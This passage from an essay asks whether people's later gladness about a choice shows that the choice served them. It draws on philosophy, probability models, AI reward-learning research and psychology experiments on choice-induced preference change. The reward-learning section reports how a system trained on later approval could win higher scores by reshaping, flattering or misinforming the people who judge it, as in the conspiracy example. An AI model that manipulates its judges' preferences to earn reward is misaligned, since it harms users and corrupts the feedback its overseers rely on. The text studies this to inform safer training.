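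Wallace's critics doubt that gladness has to extend so far. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Wallace's book in the London Review of Books, proposes something like a statute of limitations, so that we take much of the past as given and affirm or regret only what came after it. Jones points out that if we condemn the disasters that brought together the ancestors of people we love, those people could not accuse us of loving them too little. Lenman imagines a father who storms out to confront a man who has been selling drugs to his son, moments before a gas leak blows up the house. The father can be glad to be alive and still regret the drug dealing, because he can wish that something else had got him out of the house.

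*Can We Intend the Past* objects instead that we affirm or regret the past only once we have stopped seeing it as a matter of choice. On this view, Ana's "I'm glad I stayed" need not mean that she would make the same choice again.

An interviewer can ask people about their attachments separately from their decisions, whoever is right about the distant past. Even Wallace's young mother can say both that she should not have conceived when she did and that she would not undo it. Ana might likewise say that she is very glad she met Tomas and that turning down the job was a mistake.

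### When parents' testimony is reliable

However, a mother may be glad because having a child has shown her something valuable that she could not have appreciated beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what having a child is like before having one. If Paul is right, then when we discount parents' gladness as mere attachment, we may be ignoring the people who know most about the matter.

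Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, doubts Paul's claim, partly because she learned a great deal about parenthood from a close friend before she had a child. But she agrees that people can tell us the value of an experience we can't imagine. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they anticipated, and all are glad they opened it. They don't seem deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. It would then be rational to open the box without knowing what is inside.

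The people in this example are glad, but an observer can also see that their lives seem to have improved. The evidence about parents is more mixed, since Paul cites studies in which they are often less happy than people without children. Harman replies that parenthood is valuable mainly for its deep meaning, not for ordinary happiness. A hedonist would not accept that reply, but it fits theories on which well-being includes more than pleasure. Even so, whether parenthood has this deeper value or parents are simply attached to their children, we would expect to find parents who are less happy from day to day but would never undo their choice.

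To tell these apart, Harman recommends asking people for their reasons. She imagines Cecile, who can't picture being a parent and asks her friends whether it is worth it. If a friend says having a child made her life better, and her main reason is that she would not otherwise have had her daughter, Cecile should doubt the claim. If the friend has thought about what is good and bad in her life and what would have been good and bad in a childless one, her attachment to her daughter is no longer a reason to doubt her.

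Harman gives two examples of parents who see their situations clearly. One says she should not have had a child as a teenager, but she loves her son and would not change anything. The other says she can't tell from loving her child whether she chose well, but when she considers what she gained, what she gave up and how she would otherwise have lived, she can see that her life is richer. Both would say yes if asked only whether they were glad.

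Cecile's friends may still be wrong about the life they didn't live. Harman notes that each of them knows only one of the two lives from the inside, and that people may play down the alternative or idealise it. Cecile can partly make up for this by asking older people who never had children. It is harder to correct for reasons that sound like a fair comparison but came to mind only afterwards. If Ana is glad mainly because of Tomas, she may still say, and believe, that she is glad because she has learned so much from her manager.

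## Formal models of what later approval shows and what it rewards

We can use probability theory to calculate how much more confident we should be that staying served Ana once we hear that she is glad she stayed. The calculation requires a few figures that nobody has, so the ones below are invented.

### How much approval tells us

Suppose a thousand people, like Ana, followed an AI adviser's advice on a hard choice. The outcome served 500 of them, meaning that it was better for them than the alternative would have been, and did not serve the other 500. Assume for now that nobody adapts. People still misjudge their own lives, so a year later 90 per cent of those the outcome served approve of it, and so do 20 per cent of those it did not serve.

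Approval is then 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as probable if the outcome served the person as if it did not. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 would mean that approval was no evidence either way. Before hearing from Ana, we thought the odds that the outcome had served her were even, or 1 to 1. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer, because the outcome served 450 of the 550 who approve.

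Now suppose that a share *a* of the people who would have disapproved come round to the outcome, whichever group they belong to. The approval rates become

served: 0.9 + 0.1*a*

not served: 0.2 + 0.8*a*

The second rate rises faster because that group has many more people with something to come round to.

| Share who come round (*a*) | Approval if served | Approval if not served | Likelihood ratio of approval | Chance that the outcome served an approver | Chance that it served a disapprover | Disapprovers per thousand |
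|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% | 450 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 61% | 11% | 225 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% | 11% | 45 |

If half of the disappointed people later come to approve, Ana's approval raises our confidence from 50 to 61 per cent. If nine in ten do, our confidence rises only to 52 per cent, so asking her is hardly worthwhile.

Adaptation weakens approval as evidence, but it only makes disapproval rarer. The share who disapprove is 0.1(1 − *a*) among those the outcome served and 0.8(1 − *a*) among the rest. The 1 − *a* cancels, so the likelihood ratio is 1/8 for any *a* below 1. If Ana says she wishes she had gone, the chance that staying served her falls to 11 per cent, however readily other people come round.

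We therefore need to know *a* to interpret approval, but not to interpret a complaint. We also can't work out *a* from the approval rate. In the table's middle row, 77.5 per cent of the thousand people approve, but the same percentage would approve if nobody adapted and the advice had served 82 per cent of them. We have to estimate *a* from other evidence, such as studies that follow people through a loss.

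The asymmetry would reverse for people who tend to want whatever they don't have, like Elster's man who prefers London when he is in Paris. If the same share of would-be approvers in both groups disapprove instead, the ratio for approval stays at 4.5 and disapproval becomes the weaker evidence.

### When the two groups adapt differently

The ratio of 1/8 also depends on both groups coming round at the same rate. People may work harder to accept a bad outcome than to accept a small fault in a good one. Suppose that, among disappointed people, half of those the outcome did not serve come round, and none of those it served do. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for approval and 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4 for disapproval. If a person complains, the chance that the outcome served them is now 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent before.

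If nine in ten of those who first disapproved come round in the badly served group, and still nobody does in the well served group, 92 per cent of the badly served approve, compared with 90 per cent of the well served. A complaint would then be a slight sign that the outcome had served someone, because nearly everyone with a serious grievance has stopped complaining. The widows near Calcutta in 1944 may be a real example, since they were probably less healthy than the widowers but reported ill health far less often.

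Hedonists may say that a person who has truly come to feel content has benefited. If half of those who would have disapproved come to approve, 200 of the 400 badly served people among them are now content. If we count those 200 as served, the outcome served 675 of the 775 people who approve, or 87 per cent, up from 82 per cent without adaptation.

Much of that improvement comes from counting more people as served. The outcome has now served 700 of the thousand, so even before Ana said anything we would think it 70 per cent likely to have served her, and the likelihood ratio of her approval is only 2.9. We have also changed what "served" means, so the 87 per cent is the probability that Ana is doing well, not that staying was better for her than going.

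### Approval as a target

Developers may also want to reward a system in training for advice that people approve of a year later. With the same invented figures, an adviser that serves half its clients gets 55 per cent approval if nobody adapts. Serving all of them would raise this to 90 per cent. But if the adviser still served only half, and nine in ten of the disappointed came to approve, it would get 95.5 per cent, so it would score higher by making people easier to please than by giving perfect advice.

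Adaptation also reduces the reward for advising well. The gap in approval between good and bad outcomes is 0.7(1 − *a*), so it falls from 70 percentage points with no adaptation to 7 when nine in ten adapt.

To study such incentives, we need a model in which a system's actions can change the person who judges them. Researchers usually describe the training of an AI system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. This suits chess, where the value of a win doesn't change during the game.

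People's judgments don't stay fixed in this way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore define a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the states of mind that the person can be in, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T, a rule giving the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the action
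- R, a separate reward function for each state of mind

The same person can now score the same step differently in different states of mind. A state of mind includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. θ would change if Ana discovered that her manager is a good teacher, and also if she lowered her expectations of work. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but argue that current methods of learning what people want can't fully separate the two.

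### Choosing who judges

In their main example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. If it exposes him, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state of mind. He scores the two actions as follows.

| | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
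| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each row also applies to steps when Bob is in the other state. For example, in his natural state he would not want the system to show him conspiracy theories even if he had become a believer. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so somebody has to decide which set counts.

Write R(*t*; θ) for the reward that a person in state of mind θ gives to step *t*. Over *n* steps, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, the person begins in state θ₀ and ends in state θₙ. Three ways of adding up the rewards give these totals if Bob starts in his natural state:

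| Objective | Total reward | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(*t*; θₜ) | 10*n* | 100*n* − 200 |
| Final reward | Σ R(*t*; θₙ) | 10*n* | 100*n* |
| Initial reward | Σ R(*t*; θ₀) | 10*n* | −100*n* |

With real-time reward, Bob scores each step as it happens. He gives conspiracy theories −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. Over two steps these scores total 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but over three steps they total 100, compared with 30. The best policy over three or more steps is therefore to convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time.

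A final-reward objective scores everything the system did by the person's judgment at the end. Converting Bob is now the best policy even with only one step, because he looks back on it as a believer and scores it 100. He would have scored it −100 when it happened, but the objective leaves that score out. Carroll and colleagues say the objective gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people.

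Training an adviser on what Ana says a year later comes close to a final-reward objective, and the problem can arise even if the adviser never deceives her. Suppose, again with invented figures, that another year in her old job would lower Ana's expectations and she would rate it 8 out of 10. The new job would raise her expectations, so she would rate it 7 and, looking back, give the old job only 4. An adviser scored on her final judgment does better by telling her to stay, because her lowered expectations lead to the higher rating. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so the adviser can learn to give this advice without intending to lower her expectations.

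The usual argument for final reward is that people tend to judge better with hindsight, and in some cases final reward does steer a system well. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show a user clickbait or real news. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, which gets a better response at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Under final reward, real news is the better choice because a disillusioned user would judge the recommendations harshly. Later judgment is a useful check when bad treatment makes people harder to please, but it doesn't work in Bob's case because his treatment makes him easier to please.

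Carroll and colleagues also see a resemblance between final reward and the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. A system trained this way could get higher ratings by flattering its judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information, though how much real systems do this is an empirical question.

### Why the original judgment is not enough

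The initial-reward objective, which would let Ana's judgment at the start settle the matter, protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever recovers. A therapy chatbot trained this way could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought because its user approved of them when training began.

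The objective does not always leave people as they are, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. His initial judgment implies that the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score each step of that life −10 as he lived it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even a cleverer formula could not pick the right judge each time. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100. Bob's numbers are the same, and the two cases change in the same way from step to step. A formula that uses only the numbers must therefore treat them alike, although many people would say that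 the trainer should nudge Diana and that nobody should convert Bob.

Howard's condition is that the person would reasonably be glad of the action and reasonably regret its absence. It has the same problem, because neither Bob nor Diana would regret being left alone. We might judge Diana's contentment on the couch less reasonable than Bob's contentment without conspiracy theories, but only by using information that the rewards don't contain.

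A defender of real-time reward could reply that the scores must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for Bob, his natural self should score it low enough to outweigh all his later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two selves would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other. Adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same to both selves, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

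### Requiring every judge to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious standard, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy meets it if the person would think it at least as good as the system doing nothing, whichever state of mind they judged from. Writing EU(π; θ) for the expected total reward of a policy π as judged from state of mind θ, the condition is

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(do nothing; θ) for every θ in Θ.

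If several policies pass, the system should choose one such that no other passing policy is better judged from one state of mind without being worse judged from another. This allows a system to influence people if they would welcome the influence both before and after it. For example, a reading tutor that makes a child love books passes if the child would have wanted that all along.

Doing nothing always passes, because it is at least as good as itself. In Bob's case nothing else passes, because any policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories does worse than inaction by his natural judgment. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the trainer isn't allowed to nudge her either. Suppose Ana would prefer staying if she had stayed, and moving if she had moved. Then any advice that made one choice more likely would be worse than no advice by one of those two preferences.

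The condition is sometimes less strict. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This influence meets the condition, though Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether making him more anxious is acceptable.

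The condition also favours inaction in a way that not everyone will accept. Bob as a conspiracy theorist strongly objects to being left alone, but his objection can't rule out that option. Inaction isn't always clearly defined, either. An adviser can decline to answer Ana, but a news feed has to put some story first. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy meets the condition, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

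Two of their other objectives use inaction differently, as a baseline for how the person's mind would have changed without the system. One scores each step by the states of mind the person would have had in that case, while the other doesn't allow the system to change how the person's mind would have developed. Under both, the system leaves Bob alone, but it also leaves Diana on the couch, and under the first it still pushes Derek into poetry.

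### Improvement in small steps

Economists faced the same problem decades earlier, because they measure how well an economy works by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares preferences that depend on the economy to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is meant to measure. He thinks such preferences may still be usable as a measure if we know how they change.

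He calls a person's preferences adaptive if, whenever they prefer *y* to *x* while accustomed to *x*, they still prefer *y* to *x* once accustomed to *y*. For example, someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after getting used to living there. This technical definition even covers people whose preferences never change. It also allows a person to prefer Berlin while living in Berlin and Paris while living in Paris.

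If Ana's preferences follow this rule and she already wanted to stay, she was certain to be glad a year later, so we learn nothing new from her gladness. If she wanted to go and the adviser talked her out of it, the rule doesn't determine whether she will be glad. Her preference before she decided is therefore worth recording, whatever she says afterwards.

Von Weizsäcker compares two situations, each preferred by the people already in it, by looking for a series of steps between them. At each step, the next situation must be better by the person's current preferences, and she gets used to it before taking another step. If such a series leads from A to B but none leads from B to A, he counts B as better in a certain sense.

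This would be no use if a series of improvements could lead back to where it began, and his rule alone does not prevent that. Suppose a woman ranks three cities as follows:

| When she is used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

She moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. She wants each move before she makes it and is glad of it afterwards, but she ends up where she started.

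Von Weizsäcker proves that such circles are impossible under further conditions. Small changes must not cause sudden reversals of preference, people must always prefer more of everything, and preferences must satisfy a technical condition on how they can differ. The proof is much shorter if we assume instead that utility is comparable across a person's changing preferences, and that people are happiest with any situation once they are used to it. Write U(*y*; *x*) for the utility of situation *y* to someone used to *x*. Along a series of improvements,

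U(*x*₀; *x*₀) < U(*x*₁; *x*₀) ≤ U(*x*₁; *x*₁) < U(*x*₂; *x*₁) ≤ U(*x*₂; *x*₂) …

Each move raises her utility because she wants to make it, and getting used to the result never lowers her utility. She therefore can't return to her starting point, where her utility was lower. But if utility means pleasure, hedonic adaptation casts doubt on the assumption that getting used to the result never lowers it.

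He also proves a converse. If a series of improvements never leads back to where it began, and people's long-run purchases at given prices don't depend on their initial tastes, then situations can be ranked on a fixed scale V, with V(*y*) greater than V(*x*) exactly when a series of improvements leads from *x* to *y*. Economists could then still speak of progress even though tastes change.

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) contrasts adaptive preferences with what he calls "anti-adaptive" preferences, which make people think better of whatever they have left behind. A planner could lead such people back to where they started by offering one apparent improvement after another, so von Weizsäcker's method could not rank outcomes for them.

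### Elster's objections to satisfied preferences

Elster objected in *Sour grapes*, among other things, that satisfying preferences gives no guidance if they adapt without limit. Von Weizsäcker avoids this problem by assuming that people always prefer more of everything. His consumers would accept a larger basket of the same goods however poor they are and however used to poverty. The theory therefore leaves out anyone who has truly stopped wanting more, the case that makes adaptation most troubling.

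Elster also doubted that satisfying an adapted preference is good enough, even if we know exactly what the preference is. Von Weizsäcker's account of freedom suggests a reply. He compares choices in a free society to secret ballots, which count no matter what caused people to vote as they did. This is a good reason to let Ana live where she likes without questioning her motives. But her right to choose doesn't show that her choice served her, just as a valid vote doesn't show that the winning candidate will be good for the voter.

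The most difficult case for von Weizsäcker's view is what he calls "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce new products that most people would reject beforehand but approve of once they have them. He regards the freedom to do this as an advantage of markets, because majorities tend to vote for the status quo. But the system that converts Bob also wins approval only afterwards. By von Weizsäcker's own standard, later approval isn't enough to make such a product an improvement. The product must also be reachable through a series of smaller changes, each of which people would have wanted in advance.

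### Proposals to govern preference change

Some researchers have concluded that developers should judge how a system changes people's preferences as well as how well it satisfies them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats this as a control problem, in which an engineer keeps a changing quantity, here a person's preferences, within acceptable limits. It divides preferences into passing wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and lasting values. A system might satisfy passing wants while weakening the others, for instance by giving someone an enjoyable evening of videos every night until she no longer thinks of herself as a reader.

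Kanwal and Tran want changes in preferences to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation, and empowering. These criteria could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the reward numbers can't do. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's new preferences are badly grounded, while Diana may have learned something true about how exercise makes her feel. The requirement of reflective endorsement helps less, because the converted Bob might reflect and endorse his new beliefs. Someone still has to decide whether he should reflect before or after the change.

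A Google DeepMind paper considers what happens when people and their assistants keep shaping each other. In the model that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, set out, an assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values:

estimate tomorrow = λ × user's values today + (1 − λ) × estimate today

This has the same form as the equation for the level of comfort people get used to, so the estimate always lags behind the user's values. At each step, those values also move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that would suit current conditions. Friends and chance affect them too.

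A numerical example that leaves out friends and chance shows the danger. Suppose the best-suited values drift by 0.01 at each step, and λ and *w* are both 0.1. If the assistant has no influence (α = 0), the user settles 0.1 behind the values that would suit her. If α is 0.3, she settles 0.4 behind, because the assistant keeps drawing her back towards her past. But in both cases she is exactly 0.1 away from the assistant's estimate of her.

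In the model, how much people use an assistant depends only on that last distance, so she would rely on it just as much in the second case, though her values now suit her circumstances far less well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and recommend assistants whose alignment adapts as conditions change. The trap is another reason not to treat continued use of an assistant as a sign of benefit.

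But their measure of benefit has its own weakness, because a user does well in the model by having values that fit the norms around her. Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay at the brick kiln would count as a good fit, and a woman who began to resent the lower pay would lose utility. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social pressure can be a moral necessity, and they don't offer the model as an ethical standard.

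Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would value an AI system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what they would have had without it. Ruan avoids relying on satisfied wants because a system may have helped create the wants it satisfies. On this approach, a system gets no credit for converting Bob just because he enjoys the result. To apply the approach to Ana, we would need to know what she could have done and become in the other city, and we can't learn that from her being glad she stayed.

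## Experiments on coming to like what one was given

How much to discount Ana's approval depends on how many people would come to like an outcome simply because it was theirs. Nobody can send Ana to both cities to test this, but psychologists can give people posters, photographs and test scores, often at random, and measure how much more they like what they were given.

### Choosing between two posters

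In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several household products, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate the products again. People rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Over the next fifty years, researchers found the same widening gap, or "spread", with art prints, music albums and jobs.

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who picks one print over another gives up whatever she liked about the second. If she decides that the second print was never much good, the discomfort goes away. Ana would be doing the same if she talked down the other city after declining the job.

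Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings would spread apart even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose a man's true liking is 6 out of 10 for poster A and 8 for poster B. His ratings vary by a point or so, as most people's do, and the first time he happens to give both posters a 7. The experimenter sees a tie and asks him to choose. He takes B because he likes it more. When he rates the posters again, his ratings will on average be 6 and 8. The experimenter records that the chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, although his liking for them hasn't changed.

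Testing more people doesn't remove this bias, because each person chooses between the posters using preferences that the first ratings missed. The errors therefore all go in the same direction and don't cancel out.

The usual comparison group, whose members rated everything twice and never chose, did not solve this problem either. Researchers could not know which item these people would have chosen, so they measured whether the item first ranked higher had moved further ahead in the second rating. To use the same measure for the choosers, they excluded those who had picked their lower-ranked item, typically about a quarter. The comparison group still included people like these, whose rankings were likely to shift towards the lower-ranked item.

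An experiment with young children shows how large the error can be. Call three things a child seems to like equally A, B and C. The child first chooses A over B, and then chooses between B and C. A child who takes A over B probably ranks the three ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C only in the first of these, so about a third of the children should pick B even if none of them has changed their mind. In the experiment 37 per cent did, compared with 53 per cent of children who had received A without choosing it. A figure below half is also what we would expect if rejecting B had made it less attractive, so the result doesn't show that it did.

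Chen and Risen then measured the error directly. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints, and later ranked them again. All of them also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half before the second ranking and half after it. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 ranks. Among those who chose after it, the prints moved apart by 1.75 ranks, even though these students had not yet made their choice. The difference between the two groups was well within the range of chance.

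Those students had made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they chose. In a second study, 100 students knew that they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 ranks for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not, so perhaps half of the apparent effect was real. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about six times in a hundred.

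Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem Chen and Risen offered in support is incorrect as stated, though a narrower version survives. The practical problem doesn't depend on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of experiments on imaginary people whose preferences never changed, and the ratings still spread apart. They spread more after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern researchers had taken as a sign of dissonance, because an easy choice adds little information to the first ratings.

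### What is left after the correction

One way round the problem is to use a choice that can't reveal a preference. Sharot and colleagues (2010) did this in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* by asking people to rate holiday destinations and then choose blind between pairs of them. The screen showed nonsense letters for two milliseconds, but participants believed they were the names of two destinations, flashed too briefly to see consciously. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer openly made the choice for them, their ratings did not change.

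If that contrast holds outside the laboratory, an adviser who persuades Ana but lets her make the final choice may get more approval than one who assigns her the same city.

Researchers pool such results using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Izuma and Murayama combined the four corrected studies they considered sound and got a *d* of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people. They found a *d* of 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that journals had published only successful studies.

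So choosing something does make people like it somewhat more. With a *d* of 0.40 and bell-shaped scores, a random person from a group that has chosen would show a larger shift than a random person from a group that has not about 61 per cent of the time. If choosing had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large online experiment with real money and published their plan before collecting data. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was either obviously better or obviously worse, as decided at random. If the target offered an even chance of £10, for example, the better alternative might offer an even chance of £12, and the worse one an even chance of £8. Almost anyone who likes money will reject the target when the alternative is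 better and take it when the alternative is worse, so the choice is not evidence of their tastes. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Those who had earlier taken the target chose it about as often as those who had rejected it.

This tested only the effect of having chosen. Participants had no sacrifice to explain away, since nobody regrets turning down £8 for £10. An even chance of £10 also leaves little to reinterpret, whereas someone can always find new merits in a painting or a city. Ana's decision involved a real sacrifice and plenty to reinterpret, so it is closer to the poster case.

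### Testing dissonance on five thousand people

The corrected experiments show that liking changes, but not that dissonance causes the change. Psychologists have mostly tested dissonance differently, by having people write an essay against their own opinion. They remind some writers that taking part is voluntary and instruct the rest to write the essay. Someone who feels free can't blame the experimenter for what she wrote, so according to the theory she should feel more dissonance and shift further towards the essay's position. The earlier analysis that gave 0.61 for free choice gave 0.81 for this method, the largest figure for any dissonance procedure it compared.

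Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment that had reported a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with ten people in each group. The writers who had been reminded of their freedom had much the same attitudes afterward as those who had not. Both groups differed from a third group, who had written about something neutral.

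Arguing for a position moved people towards it, and feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference. Some psychologists disputed this conclusion in published commentaries. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, replied that much of the older work used samples too small to be reliable.

A difference between the tasks may explain why this result can seem to conflict with the blind-choice experiment, where ratings rose only if people thought they had done the choosing. The people whose computer chose for them did nothing, while even the instructed essay writers had to come up with arguments. People may be moved by working out a case for something, whether or not they feel responsible for it.

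If an interviewer asks Ana to list the reasons why staying was right before asking whether she is glad she stayed, listing them may make her report being happier with the decision. The replication also gives no support for using people's sense of freedom to decide whose approval to trust. Under dissonance theory, an interviewer could have discounted the approval of people who felt responsible for their decision and trusted the rest.

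### Photographs that could not be exchanged

Ana can't undo her decision. Gilbert and Ebert suspected in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002) that this alone makes people more content. They taught Harvard students to develop photographs, had each student make two prints that meant something to them, and asked them to give one away. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, while the others couldn't change their decision.

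A few days later, the students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other print, than the students who could. The correlation between being unable to swap and growing fonder was 0.45, where 1 is a perfect relationship. About a week after that, when nobody could swap any longer, it was 0.39 and not clearly distinguishable from chance. Only one student had asked for an exchange, so for nearly everyone the difference was in having the option rather than using it.

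The comparison included just 25 students, who knew before choosing whether they could change their minds. Those whose choice was final may have chosen more carefully and so had better reason to be pleased. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which students chose between the posters they had ranked third and fourth out of nine, and learned only afterwards whether they could change their minds. Fifteen minutes later, the students whose choice was final had moved their poster up by about 0.7 of a rank, and the others had not moved theirs. Since the two groups differed only in what they heard after choosing, Chen and Risen's objection should apply equally to both and can't explain the gap. However, the experiment included only 29 people, and the result was only just statistically significant.

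Other students in both experiments predicted how they would feel, and none of these groups expected the chance to exchange to make a difference. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 more people, two-thirds said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges, though that version left people less satisfied. If people are this unaware of the effect, Ana could sincerely say that losing the offer has nothing to do with her being glad.

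It is less obvious which group judged its posters better. Gilbert and Ebert imagine two buyers of a tiny sports car. The one who can't return it enjoys feeling like an astronaut, while the one with a refund period keeps noticing how cramped it is. Either buyer may be exaggerating. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three further studies of the effect, and its full title adds that the grass is "also very brown over here". A person still wondering whether to leave may well dwell on faults she would otherwise forgive. If Ana has an open offer from another employer, her complaints about her job could be a little too harsh, just as her praise may be too generous when she has no other offer. Researchers have looked for the same pattern where much more is at stake, among patients with permanent and reversible colostomies.

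### Defending a choice one never made

People can also come to approve of an outcome because they are mistaken about what they chose. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. People are better at catching swaps in their moral and political opinions, but still miss half or more.

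Johansson et al. (2013) then tested whether the swap affected later choices. People who had received the face they had not chosen picked it more often when they saw the pair again, and rated it as more attractive. This is strong evidence that liking can follow a supposed choice, because the artefact in the poster experiments would have the opposite effect here. These people had preferred the other face when they first chose, so without a real change in preference they should have gone back to it.

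Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such changes last by secretly reversing some of people's answers to a political survey. A week later, people's opinions were still closer to the reversed answers. The shift was larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers, which fits the result for the essay writers.

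Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on the kind of ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better answer in twenty pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked why they had picked it. They objected to only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

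But most of those who kept quiet had not clearly come round. Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations plainly defended the wrong answer. A third still reflected the original preference, as if the participant had remembered the first answer without looking closely at the second. Wu's participants were also judging unfamiliar text that they had no stake in, and only one answer was on the screen when they explained their choice. Ana is unlikely to forget which city she lives in, though she might more easily forget why she chose it.

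A mistaken label matters to developers whether or not the person who gave it has changed their mind. Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels used to train two reward models, which are programs that learn to score answers the way people do. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the margin by which the models favoured the better answer. The damage hardly showed in a standard accuracy check, where reversing a tenth of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

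Wu also tested whether AI judges would do better than people. Most of the fifteen models, all from older generations, corrected the experimenter when told they had picked the other answer. But some relied on the reasons they had just written down. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52 per cent of the false attributions, up from 1.5 per cent.

### Making peace with the inevitable

In all these experiments people chose something, or thought they had. But people don't choose much of what happens to them, and they may come to like that too. Gilbert and Ebert mention earlier studies in which voters who had opposed a candidate discovered strengths in him once he was elected, and school pupils became keenly aware of a college's faults once it had rejected them.

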